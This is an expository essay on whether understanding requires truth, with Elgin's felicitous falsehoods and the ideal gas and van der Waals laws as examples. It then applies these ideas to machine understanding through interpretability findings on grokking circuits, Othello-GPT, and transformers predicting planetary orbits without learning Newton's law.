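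The network must be in reflective equilibrium. People reach this by adjusting their commitments to fit together, until they form a coherent whole that is at least as reasonable as any available alternative. Fiction can be coherent too, so Elgin also requires the network to be grounded in fact, to respond to evidence and to support inferences that are not trivial. Malfatti (2020), in *Introduction to the topical collection “True enough?”*, illustrates the difference with the supermoon, a full moon that looks unusually large. Accepting astronomy probably gives people an understanding of it, but accepting astrology does not.

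Gordon (2019), in *Elgin on understanding*, describes a version of the case of the creationist who teaches evolution without believing in it. In this version the teacher, Stella, runs advanced seminars and fully appreciates how the theory holds together. Gordon suggests that Stella may well understand evolution. Elgin replies that Stella understands the theory, much as a literary scholar understands *Paradise Lost*, but not how the diversity of life came about. This follows from Elgin's definition of understanding, which requires acceptance, but it is hard to believe if Stella can predict what would happen to a population under new conditions as well as her colleagues can.

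### Exemplification

Elgin uses exemplification, an idea she takes from Nelson Goodman, to explain how reasoning from a falsehood could teach anyone about the world. A symbol exemplifies a feature if it has the feature and also refers to it. A paint sample, for example, exemplifies its colour. It is also small and made of card, but it does not exemplify those features, and people choosing a paint ignore them.

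Models work in a similar way, according to Elgin, who adapts a scheme from R. I. G. Hughes. A model represents a target. Scientists reason within the model, following its rules, and then attribute some of the results to the target, so they have to know which results carry over. James Clerk Maxwell modelled the electromagnetic field as a set of spinning vortices with small idle wheels between them. The wheels helped him work out relations that hold in both mechanical and electromagnetic systems, though he did not think they existed in space.

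Elgin calls a model or idealization of this kind a felicitous falsehood. It misrepresents its target in a way that makes some real feature of the target easier to see. She adds that this must not be an accident, so a wild guess that happened to point someone towards a real pattern would not qualify.

A simple case is the usual diagram of the Earth's orbit, which shows an obvious oval even though the real orbit's longest and shortest diameters differ by only about one part in 7,000. A pupil can correctly learn from the oval that the orbit is an ellipse, but would misread the diagram by measuring it to find the orbit's proportions.

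### The ideal gas

Elgin's main example is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

Here P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas in moles, T its temperature above absolute zero and R a constant. Elgin often describes the law as being about molecules that have no size and do not attract one another, but no such molecules exist. Doyle, Egan and colleagues, in *Non-Factive Understanding*, defend her conclusion but correct this description, because the law relates only properties of the gas as a whole. The false assumptions belong to the theory from which physicists derive the law. Doyle and colleagues give a derivation in which the particles do not interact at all. This cannot be strictly true of any gas with a definite pressure and temperature, because a gas settles into such a state only if its particles interact a little.

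In 1873 Johannes van der Waals proposed an equation that makes some allowance for both the size of molecules and their attraction. For one mole of gas it is:

P = RT/(V − b) − a/V²

The constant b accounts for the space the molecules take up, which raises the pressure, and a accounts for their attraction, which lowers it. For carbon dioxide, b is about 0.0427 litres per mole and a is about 3.59 in units of litres and atmospheres. At 273 K, the freezing point of water, RT is about 22.4 litre-atmospheres per mole.

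If one mole occupies 22.4 litres, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 1 atmosphere. In the van der Waals equation, the size of the molecules adds about 0.002 atmospheres and their attraction takes away about 0.007, which leaves 0.995. If the same gas occupies only 1 litre, the ideal gas law gives 22.4 atmospheres. The size of the molecules now adds 1.0 and their attraction takes away 3.6, which leaves 19.8.

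| Volume of one mole | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation | Error of the ideal gas law | Effect of halving the volume, by van der Waals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.4 litres | 1.00 atm | 0.995 atm | About 0.5% too high | Pressure rises 1.99 times |
| 1 litre | 22.4 atm | 19.8 atm | About 13% too high | Pressure rises 1.75 times |

The ideal gas law implies that halving a gas's volume always doubles its pressure. This is almost exactly true of a thinly spread gas, so the law is true enough there for nearly any purpose. Someone who uses the law for such a gas also learns that the attraction between its molecules, though real, hardly matters.

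At 1 litre, the ideal gas law is true enough to show that squeezing the gas raises its pressure considerably, but not to predict the pressure closely. An engineer who asks why the pressure is nearer 20 atmospheres than 22 needs to know about the attraction between molecules, which the ideal gas model leaves out. If the engineer keeps squeezing the gas at 273 K, the carbon dioxide turns to liquid at about 34 atmospheres, which an ideal gas would never do. The van der Waals equation is also an idealization, and even at 1 litre it gives a slightly higher pressure than that of real carbon dioxide.

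No single percentage separates models that are true enough from those that are not. In an example from Doyle and colleagues, physicists treat liquid helium as a gas of particles that do not interact and calculate that it should change into an unusual quantum state at 3.3 K. Liquid helium does make such a transition, becoming a superfluid that flows without friction, but at 2.17 K. The model leads physicists to expect the transition, even though the calculated temperature is about 50% too high and liquid helium is not a gas.

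More accurate gas equations exist, such as the virial equation, which has a series of correction terms that physicists can extend as far as they like. Elgin nevertheless thinks the ideal gas law gives a better understanding when the corrections make no difference. She draws on Paul Grice's rule that a speaker should not give more information than the purpose of the conversation requires. Listeners assume that whatever a speaker mentions is relevant, so someone who sees a long row of correction terms will look for what they contribute.

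### Could truths do the same work?

Michael Strevens offers a way to keep understanding factive. In a passage quoted in Ross (2021), *The Truth About Better Understanding?*, he argues that an idealized explanation correctly represents certain real factors as making no difference, rather than wrongly representing fictional factors as making one. On this reading, a chemist who sets attraction to zero expresses the truth that attraction is irrelevant to the result, and the falsehood that there is no attraction is not part of what she understands.

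Elgin agrees with Strevens that the inaccuracies in a good model concern things that make no difference. But she thinks he shows only that they are harmless, and she considers them an advantage. The two disagree about the Lotka–Volterra model, a pair of equations for how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall together. Strevens considers it incomplete because it leaves out how particular species breed or hunt. Elgin replies that the omission lets biologists see the same pattern in cheetahs and gazelles as in starfish and molluscs.

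She also doubts Insa Lawler's proposal that one can extract the true part of an explanation and discard the model. The extracted statements might be true, but the model may have been the only reason to believe them. This is a good point about evidence, but it is less clear that it bears on content, since people often learn something by a method that is not part of what they learn.

Nawar (2019), in *Veritism refuted?*, makes the more direct proposal that a suitable truth can replace the falsehood. Veritism is the view that truth is the fundamental epistemic value. A veritist can say that PV = nRT holds approximately, or that it is a limiting law, which describes what gases approach as their pressure falls towards zero. Both claims are true. Nawar adds that it is also true that the law is an idealization, and that someone who recognises this understands more than someone who thinks the law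 is exact.

Elgin objects that explicitly restricting the law wrongly suggests that it is useless outside the stated range. Nawar answers that a speaker can cancel the suggestion by adding a sentence, and that what a speaker suggests has nothing to do with what a thinker grasps. Elgin replies that Grice's rule is good advice for speakers because leaving out irrelevant information helps people see how the relevant factors are related. Her stronger reply is that the proposed truths cannot always replace the equation in practice, because nobody can calculate a pressure from the statement that PV = nRT is a useful idealization. She concedes that "approximately PV = nRT" will sometimes do.

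Nawar has another option for any falsehoods that truths cannot replace. A veritist can also use Elgin's distinction between acceptance and belief, accepting a falsehood and valuing it as a means to true beliefs. Elgin thinks this underrates what science achieves. She says general relativity is useful for further research but is also valuable in itself, as a deep understanding of the physical world. The example does not help her much, because a veritist can value general relativity for whatever truth it contains, and physicists do not regard it as a deliberate falsehood in the way they regard molecules without size.

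One of Grimm's own standards gives Elgin better support. Omar understands why the grandfather clock is slow because he can use the pendulum formula to say what would happen if the pendulum were different. That formula is an idealization that describes a weight with no size on a rod with no mass, swinging through a tiny angle. A pendulum that swings two degrees to either side takes slightly longer than the formula gives, enough for the clock to lose between six and seven seconds a day. If understanding is partly the ability to answer what-if questions, and Omar answers them with a false formula, it is hard to deny that the formula is part of his understanding. A factivist can still insist that Omar understands only the true dependence and uses the formula to keep track of it.

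### From Ptolemy to Newton

Elgin also argues from the history of science. In Ptolemy's astronomy, the sun and planets move around a stationary Earth. Copernicus claimed that the Earth travels around the sun in a circle, Kepler changed the circle to an ellipse, and Newton showed that gravity makes the path slightly irregular. Each theory improved on the one before, and Copernicus understood the heavens better than Ptolemy even though his claim about the Earth's orbit was false. Schoolchildren make similar progress. A child who thinks humans descended from apes has some grasp of evolution, and more than one who thinks they descended from butterflies. Elgin says the first child is still strictly wrong, because humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape.

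Ross replies that truths explain all of this progress. A child who comes to believe, falsely, that humans came from apes usually also learns that humans have non-human ancestors and that they changed gradually. If two children both hold the false belief but one thinks the change happened overnight, the other understands evolution better. If two children share all the relevant true beliefs, and one adds the false belief but infers nothing further from it, that child's understanding does not improve. Ross concludes that the falsehood may cause understanding but is never part of it. Even people who gave up myths about the sky for an Earth-centred astronomy learned some truths, such as that many celestial bodies move regularly.

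This is persuasive about Copernicus and the children, who believe the falsehoods and would be better off without them. It is less persuasive about idealized models. A biologist who stopped assuming infinite populations might keep every true belief she had derived from that assumption, but she would lose her way of answering new questions. Ross would say she loses the capacity to understand more, not understanding itself. Whether Ross is right depends on whether understanding includes the ability to handle new cases, as Grimm's account of grasping suggests.

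Copernicus's success may also have been a matter of luck. Crupi (2025), in *The Case of Early Copernicanism*, discusses Maurice Finocchiaro's view that Copernicans as late as Kepler and Galileo were "right for the wrong reasons", because nothing then known compellingly supported their theory. If Finocchiaro is right, Copernicus might lack understanding on Elgin's account even though his theory was an improvement, because she requires a person's commitments to respond to evidence.

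To say that understanding has improved, we need some way to compare one person's understanding with another's. Bengson (2020), in *True Enough, by Catherine Z. Elgin*, objects that Elgin's view makes a range of simple comparisons impossible. If truth is the standard, we can at least begin by asking who grasps more of the important truths, but there may be no common standard if false models also count and the best model depends on the purpose.

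Elgin could answer that one account is better than another if it rests on better evidence and supports more correct inferences about the same questions. By that measure, Kepler clearly does better than Copernicus. But suppose Anna has only the ideal gas law, while Ben has only the virial equation and can use it competently. Ben can answer every question about pressure that Anna can, and many more. Elgin has said that the simpler equation gives the better understanding of a low-density gas. She would have to say either that Anna understands that gas better than Ben, which is odd, or that the question of who understands it better has no answer until someone specifies a purpose.

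Carter and Gordon raise a related objection to views on which understanding need not include any truths. Such views make it hard to explain why people look at the facts to settle disputes about who understands something. Elgin's requirement that an account be grounded in fact is meant to avoid this problem. The requirement is not very precise, but it still requires a chemist who uses a false model to compare its results with real gases.

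### When a falsehood is a wrong mechanism

Elgin's account suggests that we can tell a felicitous falsehood from a misidentified mechanism by asking whether the person takes the false claim literally, whether the claim shares the relevant feature with its target, and whether the person knows where the claim stops working.

Taking a model literally can turn it into a mistake. A chemist may calculate the pressure of carbon dioxide as though its molecules did not attract one another, while knowing that they do. A student who believes that they do not would get the same pressures from the same equation, but could not explain how carbon dioxide can become a liquid. The same falsehood can therefore be felicitous when the chemist uses it and a wrong mechanism when the student believes it, and nobody could tell from their calculations at low pressure which of them knew it was false.

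A false claim may also fail to share the relevant feature with its subject. According to Elgin, grasping the caloric theory of heat, in which heat is a fluid that flows from hot things to cold ones, does not amount to understanding heat transfer. The theory is useful for some calculations because heat does pass from hotter to colder things, but it cannot explain why rubbing two objects together can keep producing heat without using up any fluid.

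Knowing a model's limits matters because a person can then tell when to change models. The chemist can switch to the van der Waals equation as the pressure rises. Temp cannot make a similar change, because he takes his account of the thermometer literally and does not know that it is wrong.

Copernicus does not fit well here, because he took his circles literally and did not know where they would fail. But his theory shared an important feature with the solar system, since in both the planets go round the sun. Sharing the right feature therefore seems to matter most in judging whether a false theory is progress, while the user's attitude and knowledge of its limits matter more in judging whether it is a model or a mistake. A factivist will point out that the shared feature can be stated as a truth.

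### Grimm and Elgin on the acid theory

The ship's surgeon who credited the acid in lemon juice succeeded but was wrong about why. Grimm's view gives much the same result for him as for the man who blamed the unplugged cord. The surgeon would answer what-if questions wrongly, since he would expect sour juice without its vitamin C, vinegar, or a more acidic fruit to work. But he knows that the crew would fall ill without the juice, so Grimm might grant him a little understanding, as he does to the cook with the onions.

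Elgin does not require strict truth, but her view also implies that the same surgeon does not understand why the juice works. He believes the acid theory literally and does not know where it fails. Lemon juice is acidic, but the theory draws attention to the wrong feature. It also conflicts with evidence available after Lind published his trial. In 1700, the acid theory may have been as reasonable as any alternative, so Elgin could say that a surgeon at that time was entitled to accept it. He still would not have understood why the juice works, because she also requires an account to be grounded in fact.

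Besides agreeing on the verdict, Grimm and Elgin both think that a person who understands can say what would change if things were different. Elgin describes a student who cannot explain in words why some planets seem to reverse direction, but can show it with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. One can check that the student was not simply lucky by asking her to show what would happen if Mercury were farther from the sun. Elgin is also closer to Grimm than to Kvanvig in saying that even a true explanation does not give understanding to someone who has no reason to think it true.

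A doctor might tell sailors to picture the vitamin C in their bodies as water in a leaking tank. Food fills the tank, and scurvy begins when it is nearly empty. There is no tank, but a sailor who uses the picture can work out why scurvy takes months to appear and why a short stop for fresh fruit delays it. He is right about what his health depends on, which is what Grimm requires. Elgin would count the picture as part of what the sailor understands, whereas a strict factivist would count only the truths about diet and health that he learned from it.

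## What it would mean for a machine to understand

The safety condition and Grimm's account of understanding are both about beliefs, such as the surgeon's belief that acid prevents scurvy. Neither applies directly to a machine, because philosophers disagree about whether any AI system has beliefs.

### Whether machines have beliefs

Most of the dispute concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, a program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another through connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Training first adjusts the weights to make the network better at predicting the next word or part of a word in a huge body of text. Later training adjusts them so that the network gives the sort of answers people want.

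In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a wide range of positions on whether language models have beliefs. Some sceptics think that crediting a model with beliefs is a category mistake, while others allow it as a useful pretence. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go furthest in the other direction. They point out that people routinely and literally say that language models answer questions, and argue that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein think there is good evidence that language models have internal states that represent things, but doubt that these are beliefs, because a model's answers can change when someone rewords the question.

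If language models do have beliefs, nobody has a dependable way to find them. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested decoders that seemed to detect whether a model represented a statement as true. The decoders did worse than chance on negations of the statements used to train them. Their earlier success had probably come from detecting something that merely accompanied truth in the training examples, such as being a simple positive sentence.

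In *Machine understanding* (Chen et al., 2026), Grimm and three colleagues from cognitive science and computer science suggest that accounts like his could replace belief with other internal representations that have similar causal or explanatory content. Elgin's account requires acceptance instead of belief, but it faces a similar difficulty. Acceptance involves willingness, and it is about as hard to say whether a machine is willing to do something as whether it believes something.

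### Luck and grasping without belief

Most of the vocabulary of luck and understanding can be used without attributing beliefs to a system. We can describe what the system outputs, what it represents internally, and what it would output in other circumstances.

| Term | Applied to a person | Applied to an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Veritic luck | Her belief is true, but she could easily have formed a false one by the same method. | Its output is correct, but the same process would have produced an error after a small change in the input or its wording. |
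| Grasping | She can say how a fact would change if the things it depends on changed. | It represents what the fact depends on, and its outputs would change correctly if those things changed. |
| Misidentified mechanism | She, or someone judging her, is wrong about why her answers are correct. | The system's explanation of why its outputs are correct is wrong, or its users' explanation is. |

In one way, luck is easier to test for in a machine than in a person. An examiner can ask exact copies of a system a thousand slightly different forms of the same question, whereas a person would remember having answered it. But someone still has to decide which differences are slight, and that is philosophers' old dispute about which possible worlds are close.

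The entry for grasping assumes that a network can represent something. Millière and Buckner give two main conditions: an internal state must carry information about the thing, and the system must use that information. Suppose a language model has to continue the phrase "The keys to the cabinet". The next word should be "are", because the subject is "keys". To test whether the model represents the subject's number, researchers train a small separate program, called a probe, to read "singular" or "plural" from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is present. They then erase that information and see whether the model starts choosing the wrong verbs. Researchers who did this in 2022 found that the model got worse at agreement, so it had been using the information.

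### Two programs and a falling ball

Chen and colleagues begin with the form of the question. To ask whether a machine understands is to ask whether some system, S, understands some target, T, and people who disagree often have different systems, targets or ideas of understanding in mind. They illustrate this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP contains a table of observations and returns the entry for the time it receives. EQUATION calculates the distance d from the time t:

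d = ½gt²

On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. EQUATION can do worse because its formula, which takes gravity's acceleration to be about 9.8 metres per second squared, ignores air resistance. A ball that can't fall through air faster than 40 metres a second falls 4.85 metres in the first second, and the formula gives 4.9. After three seconds the ball has fallen 40.6 metres, but the formula gives 44.1, nearly 9% too far. A table of good measurements would have both distances right.

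Dr Benchmark thinks LOOK-UP understands falling objects better because it has the higher score. Dr Decode thinks EQUATION does, because its formula captures something about how the distances arise. They agree about everything the programs do. According to Chen and colleagues, they disagree about what constitutes understanding and what is only evidence of it. A fever, for example, is evidence of an infection but not the infection itself, and a doctor who finds the bacteria no longer needs the fever to make the diagnosis. Dr Decode sees the test score as this kind of evidence, while Dr Benchmark sees it as at least part of the understanding itself.

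On Dr Decode's model-based account, understanding consists in having the right representations, algorithms or other internal properties. Unlike LOOK-UP, EQUATION represents how distance depends on time. If an engineer changes the stored value of g to the Moon's 1.62, EQUATION correctly gives 7.3 metres for a three-second fall there, whereas LOOK-UP would need new measurements. Elgin would add that omitting air resistance does not count against EQUATION, since the formula is an idealization like the ideal gas law. The main difficulty for a model-based account is to say which internal properties matter and how to detect them reliably.

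On an ability-based account, understanding consists in what a system can do. If the relevant ability is scoring well on this test, LOOK-UP does better. But researchers usually want to know how a system handles new questions too. If the table has entries only for whole seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres, reasonably close to the true 28.9. Chen and colleagues conclude that an ability-based account can also favour EQUATION, by counting success on new cases.

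That conclusion depends on which new cases count. Suppose someone improves LOOK-UP by having it average the entries on either side of a missing time. For 2.5 seconds it now gives 29.7 metres, which is closer to the truth than EQUATION's answer, but it would still be useless on the Moon. To prefer EQUATION on ability alone, one has to hold that predictions for the Moon matter more than predictions at half-seconds. The obvious reason is that predictions for the Moon test whether a system has the right dependence inside it.

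Either account can add a requirement about causal history. When an image classifier puts a picture in "class 949", this is a judgement about strawberries because people trained the classifier on photographs of strawberries. If LOOK-UP's entries come from real measurements, it is directly connected to falling objects, though perhaps only to the objects measured, in the conditions in which they were measured. Chen and colleagues do not say where EQUATION's formula came from. If someone had typed it by hitting keys at random, the program would have the same structure and abilities, and Kvanvig and Grimm would presumably disagree about it as they do about the book of lucky guesses.

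One could also require subjective experience, but that would not readily distinguish the two programs, since there is no reason to think that either experiences anything.

Chen and colleagues turn all this into a procedure with five steps. Applied to EQUATION, it goes as follows:

1. Specify the system. It could be a general type of program, one particular program, that program with access to tools, or the program together with the people using it. Here it is the program alone.
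2. Specify the target, such as how far objects fall near the Earth's surface.
3. Choose an account of understanding, and say whether it includes requirements about history or experience. Here it is a model-based account without either.
4. Check that the evidence suits that account and is broad enough for the claim. The formula is direct evidence of EQUATION's internal structure, but it omits air, so the target should shrink to objects that air hardly slows.
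5. State the conclusion: EQUATION understands how far such objects fall, in the model-based sense.

The choice of system in the first step can change the result. Elgin thinks that someone who understands through a model must know where the model stops working. EQUATION contains nothing about its own limits, but a physicist using it knows when air resistance matters. The physicist and the program together may therefore meet Elgin's condition when the program alone does not.

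### Three kinds of connection

Nobody needs special methods to see what is inside EQUATION, but a trained network is a very large collection of numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people design the training procedure, which specifies how a network learns but not what it learns. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a trained network computes. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses discoveries from this field to argue that language models can have three kinds of understanding, each of which consists in connecting things.

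Conceptual understanding connects the many ways one thing can appear. In 2024 researchers found a pattern of activity in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they forced the pattern to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model wrote that it was the bridge. The pattern therefore affected the model's output as well as responding to its input.

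State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and keeps track of facts that change. The best evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Although it was never given the rules or shown a board, it predicted legal moves, even in games that began with an opening withheld from training. Researchers could use probes to read the state of all 64 squares from its internal activity. When they altered the internal record of a square, the network produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

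Principled understanding connects many facts through one rule. For this, Beckmann and Queloz rely mainly on a network that learned to add.

### From memorizing to a circuit

Modular addition works like adding hours on a twelve-hour clock, where nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. On this clock 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The network trained on about 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

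At first the network behaved much like LOOK-UP. It soon gave the right answer for every pair in its training set but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump from memorizing to generalizing "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the network was adding. It treats each number as a turn of a dial. To add a and b, it combines the two turns, and it scores each possible answer c by turning back by c and checking how close the dial comes to its starting point. The score is:

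cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Here k sets the speed of the dial. With k = 1, the correct answer to 55 + 71, which is 13, scores 1, but 12 and 14 score 0.998, so a small error could change the result. The network avoids this by adding the scores from five faster dials, for which k is 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 13 scores 5, while 12 and 14 score about −2. A set of connected parts that carries out a computation like this is called a circuit.

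To check that the network used these five frequencies, the researchers removed them, and its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Removing the other frequencies slightly improved its performance. The researchers also measured the circuit and the memorized answers separately throughout training. The circuit had been forming gradually well before the jump, which came as a penalty on large weights removed the memorized answers.

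The network scored close to 100% on its training pairs both before and after the change, so no one could have detected any of this from that score. For a while the network contained both mechanisms, and either could have produced a correct answer to a training pair.

Beckmann and Queloz think the finished circuit meets the main conditions philosophers have proposed for understanding why something is so. It relies on true facts about angles, replaces thousands of separate answers with one procedure and works for new pairs of numbers. It also passes part of Grimm's test, since its output changes correctly when either number changes. But the circuit works only for a clock with 113 hours, and the network cannot represent one with 114. Someone who understood modular addition could easily work out how the answers would change with the extra hour. It is safer to say that the network grasps how the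 sum depends on the two numbers, not how it depends on the size of the clock.

Later studies found related circuits in other networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes two-layer networks that in effect take a majority vote across frequencies. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) shows that the training method affects how many frequencies a network relies on. To keep 95% of their accuracy on new pairs, networks trained in the standard way needed 6.7 frequencies on average, while networks trained by an alternative rule called DFC needed 9.3. Networks with the same ability can therefore differ internally, and anyone who defends a model-based account has to decide whether such differences affect how well the networks understand.

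### Circuits alongside shortcuts

Training a small network on one task, with a penalty on large weights, favors a single tidy circuit. Large language models have room for many mechanisms, and Beckmann and Queloz call the result a "motley mix". When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, for example, one mechanism estimates the sum as somewhere near 92, another computes its last digit, 5, and together they give 95. Near the end of a game, even Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its record of the board, perhaps because simpler rules are then good enough.

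The mechanisms can also interfere with one another. Researchers found a circuit in language models that handles the logical form of an argument, whatever the argument is about. But the models are less likely to accept a valid argument if it has absurd premises, such as that all apples are "vegetations" and all vegetations are institutions. Other mechanisms respond to the content and can override the circuit.

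People rely on shortcuts too, as Millière and Buckner point out, and are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they find its conclusion believable. Beckmann and Queloz answer that people can notice a shortcut and override it, and that they look for a few principles that explain many things. They conclude that we cannot tell from a language model's success on a wide range of tasks whether it is using such principles or many separate shortcuts. They seem to overstate the contrast with people, who often fail to notice their shortcuts. But their conclusion does not depend on that contrast, because different mechanisms can produce the same correct answers, as the addition network showed.

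### Idle models and misleading scores

A system might contain a good model and not use it. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it. We would hesitate to say that this person understands gravity.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks trained on modular addition from data with so many wrong answers that they never generalized. They scored 0.40%, but their weights still contained much of the structure needed for adding, and idealized networks built from that structure scored 95.8%. If having the right structure were enough for understanding, the failing networks would have understood modular addition while getting nearly every sum wrong.

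A defender of the model-based account can require that the system use its model, which is Millière and Buckner's second condition for representation. This repair is sensible, and experiments like the one on Othello-GPT can show that a system meets the requirement. It also brings the account closer to an ability-based one, because we test whether a system uses its model by looking at what happens to its outputs.

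Ability-based accounts have the opposite problem, because a high score may reflect familiarity with the test, especially if developers have trained a system to do well on it. GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. When a law student does that, examiners reasonably infer that she can also handle cases the exam did not cover, because they know a lot about how law students learn. Chen and colleagues warn that the same inference may fail for a machine. A low score can also mislead if something unrelated to the ability lowers it.

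An ability-based account can allow for this by distinguishing performance on a test from the general ability the test is meant to measure. But then even Dr Benchmark has to treat the score as only evidence of that ability.

### Consciousness and a stake in the world

Some philosophers think that no amount of structure or ability is enough for understanding. In John Searle's Chinese Room, a man who knows no Chinese receives messages in Chinese and follows a book of instructions to produce suitable replies. Searle concludes that the man does not understand Chinese. One possible explanation is that he lacks the experience a Chinese speaker has. Experience seems especially relevant to understanding other people. In an example from Stephen Turner, a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. She means that her daughter hasn't experienced love, even if she knows the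 word.

Biological naturalists hold that consciousness depends on the detailed workings of living bodies, which have to keep themselves going. An organism has a stake in being right about the world because a mistake can kill it, and nothing comparable happens to a language model that makes a mistake. If understanding required consciousness and consciousness required life, no computer could understand anything. Millière and Buckner see an emerging consensus that current language models are unlikely to be conscious, though many researchers think future AI systems could be.

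Chen and colleagues suggest that experience may be a cause of understanding without being part of it. Perhaps nobody can form a good model of love without having felt it, but once formed, the model is the understanding. The feeling of understanding is also a poor guide, as the man with the unplugged refrigerator found. And requiring consciousness would exclude the addition network both before and after it stopped memorizing, so the requirement does not explain what improved in the network, whatever it explains about the Chinese Room.

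### Right for the wrong reason

Suppose a program always matches the verb to the nearest noun. Given "The keys to the cabinets", it correctly continues with "are". It would also continue "The key to the cabinets" with "are", which is wrong.

On a model-based account, the program does not understand agreement, because it represents the number of the wrong noun. This would be true even if it had scored 100% on a test where the two nouns always matched in number. Similarly, a model that accurately predicted the orbits of planets by a method unrelated to gravity would not understand those orbits.

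On an ability-based account, whether the program understands depends on which sentences count. It fails if they include "The key to the cabinets". But a wrong mechanism may give correct results in every case anyone is likely to meet, as Temp's thermometer does while the helper is on duty. A defender of the account must then either say that the system understands or include among the relevant abilities answering questions about unusual interventions, such as opening a window.

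Requirements about history and experience do not detect this kind of fault. The program may have learned its rule from millions of genuine English sentences, as good a history as a program with the correct rule could have. A history requirement would exclude a program that learned the correct rule from invented data that happened to be accurate, like the surgeon who relied on the fraudulent pamphlet. An experience requirement would exclude all these programs, whether their rules were right or wrong.

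A large language model might contain two rules for choosing a verb's form, one that matches it to the subject and one that matches it to the nearest noun. Both rules give "are" after "The keys to the cabinets", so only an experiment on the model's internal states could show which one produced the word. A model with both rules could get one sentence right by finding the subject and the next right only because the nearest noun happened to match the subject in number.

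## Correct predictions from the wrong mechanism: the planetary-orbit experiments

Physicists know what governs planetary motion, so they can check whether a network has learned the right rule. For most of what a language model does, it is hard to say what the right rule is. Kepler's ellipses let astronomers predict a planet's position very accurately, but they didn't explain the motion. Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that pulls each planet towards the sun, and the same law applied to problems unrelated to orbits.

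In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the Newtonian mechanics that explains them. A foundation model is a network trained on a large body of data and then adapted to new tasks.

### Predicting the orbits

The team simulated ten million solar systems, with stars of different masses and up to ten planets each. They ignored the planets' slight pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. They recorded the planets' positions at intervals of either a week or six months. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with 109 million weights to predict each position from the earlier ones.

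Text transformers predict each word from a fixed vocabulary. To use the same method, the researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network predicted one bin for x and one for y. The coordinates ran from −50 to 50 times the Earth's distance from the sun, so each bin was about two million kilometres wide.

The network's predictions for solar systems outside its training data had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Some of this accuracy is easy to achieve, since a planet often moves only a little between observations. But compared with predicting that the planet stays still, the network's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

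### Asking for forces

The researchers then fine-tuned the network, training it a little further to output the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. They used the eight planets of our solar system and gave the network the true force at 1% of the points. It estimated the forces at the other points poorly. For comparison, the researchers gave a very simple program the true positions, velocities and masses, and had it estimate each force from the two most similar examples. This program did well, so the examples contained enough information to estimate the forces.

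A larger test used 10,000 systems of one star and one planet, and asked only for the strength of the force. Newton's law for this is:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the star's, r the distance between them and G a constant. The researchers made the test easier by showing the network the force at two points in each test system. Since the masses don't change during an orbit, a network that used Newton's law could have calculated the force at every other point from either of these. For example, if the force is 8 units at a distance of 1, it must be 2 units at a distance of 2.

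To see what law the network's answers followed, the team used symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five random samples of the answers and called each sample a galaxy.

| Sample | Formula that best fitted the network's forces |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
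| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, which the same search recovered from the simple program's answers in all five samples. Three of the formulas don't include distance, which implies that the pull on a planet is the same at both ends of a long, narrow orbit.

The network was not using Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. More probably, its answers followed no short formula, and each search fitted chance patterns in its sample. One fine-tuned network produced all the answers, and the samples came at random from the same test set, so if the answers had followed any short formula, the search should have found much the same one each time.

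The team also tested three general language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with the true force at ten of them. The team told the models that a planet was orbiting the sun, but not that the numbers to be predicted were forces. The best formula was m₁ for both o3 and Gemini, and 1/(m₂ − 0.50) for Claude, so again none of the formulas included distance. This was a much weaker test. In two of the five systems the force barely changed during the observations, so a formula without distance would fit them quite well. Companies have also since replaced all three models with stronger ones.

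### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of the quantities that depend on a planet's mass, position and velocity. For a more general test, Vafa and colleagues examined the network's inductive bias, its tendency to fill gaps in the data in one way rather than another. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 8 might assume that the numbers double and continue with 16, or assume that the differences grow by 2 and continue with 14, since both assumptions fit the data.

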